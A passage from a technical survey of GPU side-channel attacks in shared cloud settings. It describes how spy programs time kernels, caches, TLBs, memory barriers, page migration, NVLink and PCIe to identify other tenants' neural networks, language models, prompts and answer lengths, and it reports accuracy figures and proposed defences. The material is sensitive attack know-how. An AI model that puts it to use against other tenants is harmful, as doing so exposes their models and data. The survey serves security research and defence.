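The main thing a spy can still learn under time-slicing or MPS is the model's size, and the best time to learn it is while the model loads. PyTorch programs often copy weights to the GPU one table at a time, in layer order. A language model with 32 identical blocks may then produce the same series of drops in free memory 32 times, which reveals the number of blocks and the size of their largest tables. If the software instead reserves space for all the weights in one request, the spy can still learn their total size. With vLLM, this total is visible after the weights load and before the server reserves the KV cache. A spy who starts watching later can't see it unless the server restarts.

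The total is most useful to an attacker who can compare it with the known sizes of published models. The attacker cannot use it to tell a model from a fine-tuned copy, which normally has the same number of weights, and it gives only a rough idea of a private design. Loading a model also leaves traces outside the memory queries. *PAGE404* (2026) identified language models from the burst of page migration as they loaded, with 72% accuracy across cloud providers.

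### Memory traffic on shared chips

Caching and reservation hide changes in how much memory a network holds, but the network must still read its weights and activations every time it runs. On a chip whose CPU and GPU share memory, a program on the CPU can detect that traffic.

*Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks* (Cieslewicz, 2022) demonstrated an attack on NVIDIA's Xavier AGX using a program that ran only on the CPU and did not use performance counters. The program repeatedly copied a 13 MB block of data and timed each copy. The block was too large for the CPU's caches, so the copies had to go through the memory controller that the GPU also used. If the victim's memory traffic lengthens a copy from 0.7 to 0.8 milliseconds, for example, the attacker's measured bandwidth drops by an eighth. A sequence of these measurements shows which parts of the network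 use memory heavily.

Each measurement took 0.7 milliseconds on average. In VGG-19, a longer version of VGG-16, convolutions lasted 3.5 milliseconds on average, long enough for about five measurements, but pooling layers lasted 0.29 milliseconds, too short for one. Cieslewicz compensated by combining 150 recordings of each network. The recordings started at slightly different moments, so they caught different parts of the short layers. Most of the benefit came from the first 25 or so recordings.

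Cieslewicz adapted a speech-recognition model to turn the recordings into layers. The model converted a bandwidth curve into a sequence of steps, much as speech recognition converts a sound wave into a sequence of letters. Each step was a load, convolution, pooling or save. Cieslewicz trained the model on randomly generated networks that resembled VGG and ResNet. The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence.

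| Victim network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| New randomly generated networks | 2.5% |
| VGG-16 | 13.6% |
| VGG-19 | 8.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 17.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 10.0% |

The thesis reports an average error rate of 5%, but the average for the four published networks is about 12%. For VGG-16, the attack made three errors in a 22-step sequence, and three convolutions are all that separate VGG-16 from VGG-19. The attack recovered layer types but not dimensions. For ResNet, which has shortcuts between layers, it found the order in which the GPU ran the layers but not how they connect.

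This is still closer to reconstruction than to matching against a list, because the classifier could describe networks outside its training data. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Cieslewicz reserved two CPU cores for the attacker's program, which normally requires administrator rights, and modified the victim's software to signal when inference was running. He describes the reserved cores as an optional way to reduce noise but reports no error rates without them. An ordinary app would have to detect the start of each inference without a signal and would share its cores with other programs.

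The attacker measures only how much data moves, so encrypting the memory would not stop this attack. Cieslewicz suggests that the memory controller could give the victim's requests priority or add random delays to the attacker's. Flooding the memory with meaningless traffic would also make the measurements noisier, but would slow down the whole device.

A server GPU has its own memory, so a program on the CPU cannot time the GPU's reads of the network's weights in this way. At most, it can detect traffic between the GPU and the server's main memory, the route that Song and colleagues exploited from a second GPU. To compete with the victim for the GPU's own memory, the attacker has to run a kernel on the same GPU.

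## What can an attacker learn by timing only its own work on a shared GPU?

NVIDIA could restrict the performance counters because few programs need them outside development. Clocks are harder to restrict because programs routinely time their own kernels. An attacker can also time its own kernels, without reading anything about the victim. It launches a task whose normal duration it knows, and if the task takes longer than usual, the delay reflects what the victim did in the meantime.

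### Measuring a neighbour's turns

Under time-slicing, a spy has to wait while the victim runs. Kim and colleagues' TimeSlice-Sandwich attack measures this wait. The spy kernel is a single thread running an empty loop. It uses almost no memory bandwidth or arithmetic units, so a busy victim cannot slow it down by competing for them, and it takes noticeably longer only when it is interrupted.

On Ada Lovelace GPUs, released from 2022, the GPU's own cycle counter cannot measure these interruptions because it stops during other programs' turns. Kim and colleagues instead used CUDA's event functions, which any user can call, to record the time before and after the kernel. The difference includes other programs' turns and has a resolution of half a microsecond.

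The researchers found the 2-millisecond limit on a turn, which NVIDIA had not fully documented, by experiment. On an RTX 3080, they ran loops of different lengths alongside a program that kept launching a 1.8-millisecond matrix multiplication. Loops shorter than 2.1 milliseconds took no longer than they did alone. Slightly longer loops took about 2 extra milliseconds, which matches one turn of the other program plus 0.2 milliseconds of overhead. The delay grew by about another 2 milliseconds each time the loop needed another turn.

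The attack uses a loop of 2.5 milliseconds, slightly too long for one turn. The loop runs for 2.1 milliseconds, waits for one turn of the victim's, and then runs for its last 0.4 milliseconds. The attacker can then calculate

victim's turn ≈ measured time − 2.5 ms − 0.2 ms.

If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted 0.5 milliseconds. A turn ends early when a program runs out of work, so its length shows how much work the victim had ready. Victim kernels that exceed the limit make the measurement ambiguous, because the GPU splits a 3-millisecond kernel into turns of about 2.1 and 0.9 milliseconds, and the spy may measure either one.

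Repeating the loop gives a sequence of turn lengths that differs between networks. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11 and produced longer runs of readings around 4.5 milliseconds. A version of VGG-13 with batch normalisation, an extra step that rescales each layer's outputs, also produced readings between 3 and 4 milliseconds.

To test the attack, Kim and colleagues had the victim train one of 20 image-recognition networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. Each recording covered one epoch, a single pass through 4,000 photographs. The attacker trained a classifier on 100 recordings per network and tested it on 50 new ones. Across three GPUs, the average F1 score was 94.8% when the victim used the same photographs as the attacker and 94.0% when it used different ones, so the attacker does not need the victim's training data.

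Other programs on the GPU make the attack less reliable because they also take turns using it. On an RTX 4090, the researchers added one to three copies of a benchmark program that solves linear equations.

| Background programs | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Same number in the attacker's recordings and during the attack | 85.87% |
| Different numbers | 67.67% |
| Worst case: one in the recordings, three during the attack | 50.16% |

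Even the worst score is ten times the 5% expected by chance. An attacker can also use nvidia-smi to estimate how busy the GPU is and choose a classifier trained under similar conditions. But the background programs were all copies of one benchmark, and a server running a changing mixture of jobs would probably be harder to attack.

As in the context-switch attacks, one reading can combine several layers. The spy also misses any victim work that runs between the spy's launches. Kim and colleagues tested only training, and classifying a single image may take only a few turns. The spy's loop needs only one thread, but it occupies the whole GPU during its turns, so the victim may notice that training has slowed.

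Under MPS, two CUDA programs no longer take turns, which removes the signal between them. But graphics programs cannot join MPS, so they still take turns with CUDA programs. An attacker could therefore identify which of 200 websites a browser was displaying about equally well with MPS off (92.11% accuracy) and on (93.56%).

Restricting counters or dividing up the cache does not stop this attack, because the spy relies on neither. Kim and colleagues suggest making the event functions less precise or restricting access to them, but expect attackers to find other clocks. Giving every program turns of equal length would remove the signal, but would leave the GPU idle whenever a program finished early. They propose doing this by assigning each program the same number of GPU shares through NVIDIA's plugin for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. That may not work, because according to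 NVIDIA's guide, extra shares do not guarantee proportionally more computing power. NVIDIA told the researchers that such leaks are difficult to eliminate without a large loss of performance, and recommended MIG or confidential computing for users with highly sensitive data.

### Probing the cache without a clock

Making timers less precise would not stop every attack of this kind. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invalidate+Compare*, detected a victim's use of the L2 cache without timing any memory access. Such timings are unreliable on GPUs because the chip's clock speed varies. On an RTX 3080, a read from the L2 cache at full clock speed takes about 530 cycles, roughly the same as a read from main memory at a quarter of that speed.

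The method relies on an instruction called *discard*, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation. It deletes a block of data from the L2 cache without first saving it to main memory. Suppose main memory holds a 0 and the spy changes it to a 1. At first, the 1 exists only in the cache. If the victim then needs the space, the GPU moves the spy's block out of the cache and saves the 1 to main memory. After the victim's turn, the spy discards its block and reads the value again. A 1 means the victim displaced the block, while a 0 means the block was still in the cache when the spy discarded it.

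A single value reveals very little, because most programs use nearly every part of the cache during a turn. The spy therefore writes seven values to each cache set, a group of slots that holds 16 blocks, and checks how many of the seven the victim displaced. These counts show how heavily the victim used each part of the cache during its last turn. On the RTX 3080, the spy could check 2,048 sets in about 6 microseconds.

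Zhang and colleagues used these maps to identify which of 50 websites a browser was displaying, with 98% to 99% average accuracy. They also recognised letters typed on an on-screen keyboard, with 68% to 98% accuracy depending on the GPU. They did not test neural networks, and large ones may be difficult targets. In a 2-millisecond turn, an RTX 3080 can read about 1.5 gigabytes from main memory, 300 times what its L2 cache holds. A layer that reads this much would displace all seven values in every set. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that can distinguish heavier use, but it also has an upper limit. SparLeak, a later attack that targets what users type or what models answer, also builds on cache probing.

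Software restrictions on *discard* would be weak because an attacker can put the instruction back into a compiled program. Zhang and colleagues think disabling it in hardware would be more effective, but they do not know whether a firmware update could do this or what other software would stop working. Alternatively, they suggest emptying the L2 cache whenever the GPU switches programs. They expect only a limited slowdown because switches are typically milliseconds apart, but they did not measure it. Emptying the cache would not stop TimeSlice-Sandwich, because the victim's turns would still differ in length.

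### Image and video decoders

GPUs also have specialised units outside their cores, such as video and JPEG decoders, which MPS does not divide up. Miao, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Veiled Pathways* that the load on an A100's JPEG decoder differs between image-recognition networks during training. Each training step decodes a batch of photographs and runs them through the network. A deeper network takes longer over each batch, so it needs new photographs less often. Decoder use was highest for AlexNet and fell steadily through ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

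The researchers show this in a graph but report no accuracy. The comparison also assumes that every network trains on the same photographs. Many training programs decode images on the CPU, which leaves nothing to observe, and text-only models have no images to decode. When the decoder is in use, an attacker can also infer the length of an epoch from its load, because programs often test the network after each epoch. Testing goes through photographs faster than training because it skips adjusting the weights.

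In this attack, the spy reads the decoder's load from NVML every 200 milliseconds, without timing anything or running anything on the GPU. If an operator blocked these queries, a spy might be able to use timing instead. When Miao and colleagues ran two video encoding jobs together, each took twice as long as it did alone, so a spy could detect another user's encoding by timing a job of its own. As a defense, the researchers suggest reserving a fixed share of each unit for each program, which would waste capacity whenever a program did not need its share. They also identified language models across MIG partitions from traffic on the PCIe link.

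### Delays from memory refresh

A feature that protects main memory from corruption can also leak information. A program that opens the same row of memory cells often enough can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack known as Rowhammer. Newer memory chips therefore count how often programs open rows in each region. When the count reaches one threshold, the chip refreshes the rows at risk. At a higher threshold, it blocks the whole region until the count falls. Programs with data in the same region share its counter, so one program's activity can delay another's reads.

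*Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spy that repeatedly reads from 64 regions of memory and times each read, using *discard* so that the reads go to main memory instead of the cache. The victim's activity delays these reads, but the delay disappears about 3 microseconds after the victim stops, too soon for a spy that has to wait for its next turn on the GPU. The attack therefore assumes MPS, which lets the spy and the victim run at the same time.

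The victim ran one of 20 programs from GPU benchmark and code-sample collections. On four consumer GPUs, the average F1 score for identifying the program ranged from 88.6% to 95.4%. One of the code samples multiplied matrices, but none of the programs was a well-known neural network. The tests covered the GDDR6 memory of consumer cards and the LPDDR5 memory of a Jetson board. The standard for HBM3, a type of memory in data-centre GPUs, includes the same protection, but the researchers did not test HBM3.

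Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose either giving each user separate counters, which would require new hardware, or using a Rowhammer defence that does not block memory. One such defence scatters neighbouring data across different rows, so that few rows become busy enough to need protection. Restricting clocks or *discard* would only make the attack less efficient, because a spy can build its own timer and clear the cache in other ways.

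### Texture fetches and asynchronous copies

*TEXAS*, a 2026 master's thesis by Motta, combines timing signals from two spy kernels. One fetches data through the texture units, which GPUs use to apply images to surfaces. The other copies data from main memory into an SM's local memory, using a path introduced with Ampere that lets the program continue with other work during the copy. Each spy runs separately beside the victim and records millions of delays.

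On an RTX 4070, the combined readings distinguished five types of work with an F1 score of 0.94: image recognition, transformers (which include language models), recurrent networks, image generation and cryptocurrency mining. The texture spy alone scored 0.93 and the copy spy alone 0.70, but both of those tests left out image generation, so it is unclear how much combining the readings helped. The tests also used the last part of the same recordings that supplied the training data, and new recordings might be harder to classify.

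The results were more mixed for individual models:

| Task on the RTX 4070 | F1 | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| GRU or LSTM (two recurrent networks) | 0.96 | 2 |
| Family of transformer | 0.89 | 4 |
| Model within Google's Gemma family | 0.82 | 5 |
| DenseNet-121, 169 or 201 | 0.63 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion or a smaller version of it | 0.63 | 2 |

Motta also estimated the number of convolutional layers in DenseNet-121, which was not in the training data. The estimates were off from the true number, 120, by 28 on average. This is weak evidence of reconstruction, because always guessing 97, the average for the six image-recognition networks in the training data, would have been off by only 23.

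The thesis attributes the delays to competition for the texture and copy hardware, but there may be another explanation. The two programs ran without MPS, so they should have been taking turns on the GPU. The spy's fetches were probably slower because the victim had evicted the spy's data from the cache during the previous turn. This would also explain why the texture spy did better. Its 1-megabyte buffer fits in the RTX 4070's L2 cache, where the victim can evict it, whereas the copy spy's 256-megabyte buffer is too large to fit.

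The choice of defence depends on what causes the delay. Motta suggests adding random delays to both paths, randomising their scheduling, or restricting the GPU's cycle counter, but tested none of these. If displaced data causes most of the delay, emptying the cache at every switch should also help, because the spy would then start each turn with an empty cache whatever the victim had done.

### What the attacks recover and require

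| Signal | What the attacker identified | Best evidence | GPUs tested | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of turns | 20 networks in training | F1 94.4% | Turing, Ampere, Ada Lovelace | Time-slicing |
| Cache contents | 50 websites, no networks | 98–99% accuracy | Ampere, Ada Lovelace | Time-slicing |
| JPEG decoder load | 4 networks in training | A graph, no score | Ampere (A100) | MPS |
| Memory refresh delays | 20 benchmark programs | F1 88.6–95.4% | Ampere, Ada Lovelace | MPS |
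| Texture and copy delays | 5 types of work, some models | F1 0.94 for types | Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Blackwell | Time-slicing |

Unlike the attacks that used performance counters, none of these attacks recovered the sequence of a network's layers or the size of any one layer. Attackers who have lost access to the counters learn less detail, but they can still often recognise a network they have recorded before.

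Memory refresh delays seem the most promising way to recover that detail. The spy in that attack took about 300,000 readings per second, enough for more than 20 during a 73-microsecond convolution like the one in GoogLeNet. But the attack needs MPS, and strangers rarely share a GPU that way. Under time-slicing, a spy cannot observe the victim's kernels as they run and can only measure the effects that remain after each turn.

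Motta had to retrain the classifier for each GPU model, and Kim and colleagues had to adjust their loop for each one. Of the five studies, only theirs measured how accuracy changes as other programs start and stop, so the other studies' high scores in the table may not hold on a busy server.

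## Does splitting a GPU into hardware partitions stop the leaks?

Most of the attacks described so far need two programs to share cores, cache or memory, either at once or in turns. NVIDIA designed Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to prevent this sharing. According to NVIDIA's user guide, each instance has its own SMs, part of the L2 cache, memory controllers, address lines to main memory, and ports on the crossbar (the switch that connects the SMs to the cache).

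NVIDIA presents MIG as a feature for both security and predictable performance, and recommends it to cloud providers with many customers. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's whitepaper on H100 confidential computing, *HCC Whitepaper v1.0*, for the claim that its design mitigates cache attacks.

### What partitioning stops

Gu and colleagues tested whether one instance could evict another's data from an H100's L2 cache. In one instance, they ran programs that read and wrote memory heavily, launched kernels, or allocated and freed memory. In the other, a spy filled every set in its own part of the cache, waited, and checked for missing data with the method from *Invalidate+Compare*. They repeated the check 1,000 times for each activity and found no evictions. A spy in another instance therefore can't use evictions to estimate how much data a layer moves, as the attacks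 on counters and caches did.

The one exception they found is that the GPU empties the L2 cache of every instance when a program in any instance closes its connection to the GPU. A program normally closes its connection only once, as it exits, so the spy learns little more than that some program has ended.

MIG also removes the waiting times that TimeSlice-Sandwich measures, as long as the two tenants have different instances, but programs within one instance still take turns. Gu and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks on caches, memory, counters and scheduling all fail across instances for the same reason, although they did not retest each one. MIG leaves some parts of the system undivided, including the power supply, so a reading of the whole board's power draw reflects every tenant's work.

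### A shared cache of address translations

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) discovered in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that MIG leaves the last level of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) undivided. They mapped the TLB by changing an entry in the GPU's address tables while a kernel was running. If the kernel kept using the old address, the TLB still held the old translation. When they repeated the measurements inside MIG instances, the last level was as large as without MIG. Further tests confirmed that one instance could push out another's translations.

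They first used this to build a covert channel. A memory access took less than 850 cycles if the TLB held the translation and more than 1,250 if it did not. The last level of the TLB has two halves, and the sender disturbed one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. The receiver timed accesses that depended on each half.

The channel also worked on a commercial service, Puzl Cloud, where the researchers registered several accounts and obtained three instances of the same A100. It carried about 31,000 bits per second with 0.2% errors, or 25,000 while the sender's instance was also training a network. At the higher speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8 milliseconds, a copy of ResNet-50 (about 26 million 32-bit weights) about seven hours, and a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights almost seven weeks. But the sender has to be malicious code already running in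 the victim's instance, such as a tampered machine learning framework.

An honest victim leaks much less, because it rarely needs the shared level. The level above it, which MIG does divide, has 2,048 entries for each large group of SMs. Each entry holds 16 translations, and a translation normally covers 2 MB of memory, so this level covers

2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB.

No instance of the tested GPUs has more than 40 GB of memory, so once a program has warmed up, it finds almost every address translation without using the shared level. When the third tenant on Puzl Cloud trained ResNet-50, the covert channel's speed and error rate barely changed. A spy could learn little through the shared level about a network that disturbs it so little.

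The warm-up does reveal which framework the victim is using. On an A30, Zhang and colleagues had a victim start training ResNet-50 in one of six machine learning frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, while a spy in another instance recorded which parts of the shared TLB the victim used in the first 30 seconds. A classifier identified the framework from these recordings with 100% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance, and it still did so when the victim trained a different network or used different images.

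The test identified only the victim's framework, although Gu and colleagues describe the attack as identifying the model. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the pattern changed visibly with the network in TensorFlow, though not much in PyTorch. A classifier might be able to identify some networks, but Zhang and colleagues did not try to build one.

Programs that use smaller memory pages may be more exposed. Unified memory can use 64 KB pages. At that size, the same 2,048 entries cover only 2 GB, so a large model would need the shared level throughout its run. This may help explain why *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* found that sharing the last level slows programs in different instances.

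Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no substantive answer by the time they published. Their software defence runs a monitor in a spare instance and floods the shared level with activity when it detects an attack. It disrupted the covert channel without slowing another tenant's training, but the operator can't rent out the instance that runs the monitor. NVIDIA says it has mitigated the TLB channel on Hopper, according to Gu and colleagues, who do not report testing that claim.

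### Kernel launches that slow a neighbour's reads

Memory barriers let a spy on a Hopper GPU detect when a program in another instance launches kernels. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a thread finish its earlier memory operations before it starts new ones. Gu and colleagues found that each kernel launch on an H100 triggers barriers that affect the L2 cache of every instance.

The first sign that one instance's barriers affect the other came from running NVIDIA's profiler on a kernel that did nothing but count. The profiler recorded about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache when the other instance was idle, and 43,000 when a program there kept launching kernels. Almost all of the additional requests were barriers. The hardware was apparently carrying out the other program's barriers in both instances, and the profiler was attributing them to the wrong kernel.

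An ordinary user usually can't run the profiler, so Gu and colleagues looked for a delay that a spy could time instead. Barriers slowed ordinary reads slightly, but too irregularly to be useful. They more consistently slowed one kind of read that seems to enforce a stricter order of memory operations. These reads took 0.7% longer, or about 11 cycles out of almost 1,600. A spy that issues many of them at once can tell when its neighbour is launching kernels.

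The number of barriers depends on how often the victim launches kernels, not on how many threads each kernel has. The spy therefore can't directly measure a kernel's size, but a long kernel delays the next launch, so the timing of the launches reflects how long the layers take. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels during one inference. The spy took 5,000 readings per second in three-second recordings. If the inference fitted into one recording, the model launched more than 6,000 kernels per second, too many for the spy to see each one. The recording shows how the launch rate rises and falls, which is enough to recognise a known model but probably not to reconstruct its layers.

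To test recognition, Gu and colleagues used 20 published language models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. They made 300 recordings of each with varying prompts. They also tried the attack on several other secrets:

| What the spy tried to identify on the H100 | Score | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | F1 94.28% | 20 |
| Length of GPT-Neo 1.3B's answer, from 30 to 100 tokens | 97.4% accuracy | 71 |
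| Prompt given to another language model, all of equal length | F1 99% | 20 |
| Light or heavy traffic in a photograph | F1 83% | 2 |
| Social network that a program was analysing | F1 98.4% | 5 |

The attack on prompts was limited to 20 that the spy had recorded in advance. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to one of several specialised parts, so different prompts produced different patterns of work. The spy identified prompts by matching these patterns to its recordings, so it could not have read an unfamiliar prompt.

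The answer's length is generally easier to measure than the prompt's, because the model produces one answer token per decode step but handles all the prompt tokens together during prefill. The spy can time each phase separately because decode launches short kernels in quick succession and causes a strong delay, while prefill runs longer kernels and causes a weaker one. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, each additional answer token lengthened decode by roughly 0.06 seconds. The spy could tell prompts apart only if their lengths differed by about 15 tokens, with an accuracy of just over 90%. For Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was so short that the prompt's length was very difficult to infer.

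These length measurements assume that the victim answers one request at a time (a batch size of one). If a server answers several together, the spy can see that answers finish at different times but can't tell which answer belongs to which prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for lightly loaded models, where a batch size of one is common. That is plausible for a personal assistant or a small internal tool, but a busy public service would normally batch requests.

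Other tenants would also interfere with the attack. In the tests on language models, the spy and the victim had the GPU to themselves. An H100 can have seven instances, and the spy can't tell whose barriers caused a delay. Gu and colleagues measured the effect of this noise only on a covert channel, where two additional programs, each launching 3,000 kernels per second, cut capacity from 1,570 to 770 bits per second. Model recognition would presumably become less accurate too.

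The attack also worked on an H200, and drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025 made no difference. It was much weaker on the A30 and A100, which belong to the older Ampere generation. Barriers still crossed between instances on those GPUs, so two cooperating programs could communicate, but kernel launches did not trigger barriers, and the attacks on language models failed. A victim on Ampere would leak through this channel only if it frequently performed other operations that trigger barriers, such as copying data to and from the GPU. The newer generation leaks more through this channel, although NVIDIA makes stronger security claims for it.

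Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. On 25 July, NVIDIA acknowledged it and asked them to wait three months before publishing, but lifted that restriction on 13 October. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for Hopper. It said that Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. This suggests that the channel is weaker on Blackwell but may still exist. Gu and colleagues did not test any Blackwell GPU.

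A victim could merge its kernels into fewer, longer ones, as Cheng and colleagues do for speed, so that the spy has few launches to detect. Merging would take a lot of work for software that relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries, which are built around short kernels. A victim could instead issue random barriers to hide its launches, but these would slow its own memory operations far more than the spy's.

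### Shared page migration on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module, the GH200, combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and the system moves data that the GPU reads often into the GPU's own memory. Hardware counters track these reads. After 256 reads, by default, a counter alerts the NVIDIA driver, which moves a 64 KB page. *PAGE404* found that MIG doesn't partition the counters or the driver, and that a spy can exploit both.

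The module has only 256 of these counters. A spy program can read one of its own pages until the count is just below the threshold, pause, and make the last few reads. If the page does not move, another program's reads took over the counter during the pause. The researchers used this to identify ten benchmark programs with about 94% accuracy, but only after changing the programs to keep their data in the CPU's memory. A model that fits in the GPU's memory would give the spy program little to observe.

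The driver is a more general source of leaks because every program on the GPU needs it. It handles page moves in a fixed series of steps, and each step may have to wait while another tenant allocates memory, launches a kernel or exits. On an idle system, a page moves after another 20 to 30 reads, so a longer delay shows that the driver was busy. The spy also used these delays to identify which of 25 CPU benchmarks a victim was running, with up to 89% accuracy, even though the victim was not using the GPU.

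The researchers tested the driver channel on the same 20 language models as Gu and colleagues and got almost the same score, an average F1 of 93.7%. In both studies, the training and test recordings came from the same kind of system. *Behind Bars* has no test comparable to the one in which *PAGE404* reached 72% accuracy across cloud providers. That figure is probably a better guide to what an attacker could do without an identical machine, although the spy had to be watching as each model loaded.

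The researchers also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, processed in total for each of 20 prompts. The totals ranged from 23 to 146 tokens, and the estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average. The spy detected when the victim's program shut down and estimated the number of tokens from the elapsed time, rather than counting decode steps. This works if the program starts, answers one prompt and exits. A server that keeps its model loaded between requests would not produce the shutdown signal, so the spy would need another way to tell when an answer ended.

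*PAGE404* assumes that each tenant has its own MIG instance and container. A container isolates a program's files and processes, but all containers on a server share one operating system and one NVIDIA driver. Virtual machines could give each tenant their own copy of the driver, but NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines does not support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Containers are therefore the strongest separation available for tenants who share that GPU.

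On other servers, a provider can combine MIG with virtual machines, but that may not close the channel completely. *PAGE404* notes that the delays could reappear in the software that manages the virtual GPUs, and cites *MIGraine*, an attack that detects page faults across MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but told the researchers it did not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse-grained and that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers replied that the attack does not require a shared physical link. On systems with several GH200 modules, they said, tenants could delay one another through the driver even without one.

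The demonstrated leak was coarse-grained. The spy recognised programs it had recorded before and estimated the length of a conversation, but it did not recover any weights, layer sizes or text. The signal may also be unreliable, since a covert channel based on the same driver delays worked in only about half of its runs.

Even a coarse leak can be useful to an attacker. Someone who knows which model a service runs can prepare inputs that exploit that model's known weaknesses. The counters may also allow finer measurements. *PAGE404* reports that a spy whose page shares a counter with a victim's page could estimate the victim's number of reads to within 5%, but it does not use this measurement against a neural network.

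The researchers have the better argument about NVLink, because the delays arise in the counters and the driver, not the link. NVIDIA's point makes more sense if it is about how providers use the hardware. If a provider never places two customers on the same GH200, neither can spy on the other in this way. But customers who rely on the isolation that NVIDIA promises for MIG would not expect another customer on the same GPU to be able to identify their model.

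None of the three teams ran its attacks with confidential computing (CC) mode on. The Ampere GPUs that Zhang and colleagues tested do not have it. NVIDIA advertises MIG together with confidential computing on its product page for Hopper and Blackwell, but it had not released a driver that supported the combination when Gu and colleagues wrote their paper.

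## Can a tenant on one GPU observe a model on another?

A tenant who does not want to rely on MIG can rent a whole GPU, but servers often hold several GPUs that share other hardware. NVLink may connect the GPUs to each other. They reach the CPU over PCIe, where several devices can share a switch, and they exchange data with main memory through the same memory controller. Researchers have built attacks on each of these shared parts.

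### Another GPU's cache

NVLink lets a program on one GPU reserve memory on another and read it directly. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) found in *Spy in the GPU-box* that this exposes the second GPU's L2 cache. When a program on GPU B reads data stored on GPU A, the data goes into GPU A's cache. A spy can therefore fill part of GPU A's cache without running a kernel there, then read the same data again and time each read. On a DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs, a read took about 630 cycles if the data was still in the cache and about 950 if another program had pushed it out.

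The researchers used these delays to estimate the size of a small network while it learned to recognise handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer, between its input and its output. The spy monitored half of the cache's 2,048 sets.

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average number of misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The averages differ clearly, but Dutta and colleagues do not report how often a single recording would identify the right size. Even a perfect attack would reveal only 2 bits here, because it chooses among four sizes and the attacker already knows the rest of the network. The spy could also see where each training epoch ended and the next began. In a separate test, it identified with 99.9% accuracy which of six sample programs was running. Nothing else was running on the GPUs in these tests.

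The spy does not need administrator rights, but its program must be able to open both its own GPU and the victim's. Users of a shared research server may have that access, but a cloud customer whose virtual machine contains only one GPU does not. Dutta and colleagues say MIG would not help because it did not support jobs that span several GPUs and could not separate reads arriving over NVLink. They consider a ban on remote memory impractical, since many large jobs depend on it. An operator can instead let each tenant open only the GPUs assigned to them, so that large jobs can still use remote memory.

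### Traffic on NVLink

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measures traffic on NVLink, the connection between the GPUs, instead of the cache on the other GPU. Its spy program repeatedly copies 256 bytes, the most that one NVLink packet can carry, from one GPU to another and times each copy. If another program sends as little as 4 bytes over the link at the same moment, the copy takes over 10% longer. Training a network on several GPUs causes many such delays because the GPUs exchange results throughout.

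NVLink also has performance counters, some of which add up the traffic of every program on the link. An attacker who can read these counters sees the victim's traffic directly, whereas the spy in *Rendered Insecure* saw only counts for its own kernels.

The victim in the main test ran one of 18 programs, ten that train neural networks and eight that simulate molecules. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The table gives the F1 score of the best of three classifiers.

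| GPUs used by the victim | P100, timing only | P100, timing and counters | V100, timing only | V100, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

The list mixed very different programs, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the attack can tell similar networks apart. The timing attack also requires the spy to copy data between GPUs that the victim is using. In the last row, the victim used every GPU in the machine, which left none for the spy alone. These results therefore apply more to users who share a server freely than to tenants who each have their own GPU.

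The counters are a greater concern for separate tenants because they also leaked between virtual machines. Zhang and colleagues gave two V100s to the victim's virtual machine and two to the spy's. The pattern in the spy's counters followed the traffic between the victim's GPUs, even though none of it crossed the link between the two machines. The spy used this pattern to identify which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%. NVIDIA's restriction on counters may not help here, because a customer is normally the administrator of their own virtual machine and can also install an older driver.

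However, the researchers created both virtual machines themselves, inside a single instance rented from Google, so they did not show that one Google customer can observe another. They also did not repeat this test with a neural network. They left newer versions of NVLink, and the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs in many newer servers, for future work.

### Congestion on PCIe

GPUs without NVLink still need PCIe to exchange data with the CPU. In *LockedDown*, Side, Yao and Zhang detected other programs' PCIe transfers by repeatedly copying data to the GPU and timing the copies. They kept the data in pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, so the GPU could fetch it without an extra copy. This raised the spy program's share of PCIe bandwidth from about 30% to 77%, enough for another program's transfers to delay its copies by a steady, measurable amount. The spy identified websites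 with up to 95.2% accuracy, and two cooperating virtual machines exchanged up to 90,000 bits per second. In both attacks, however, the programs shared a GPU rather than running on separate ones.

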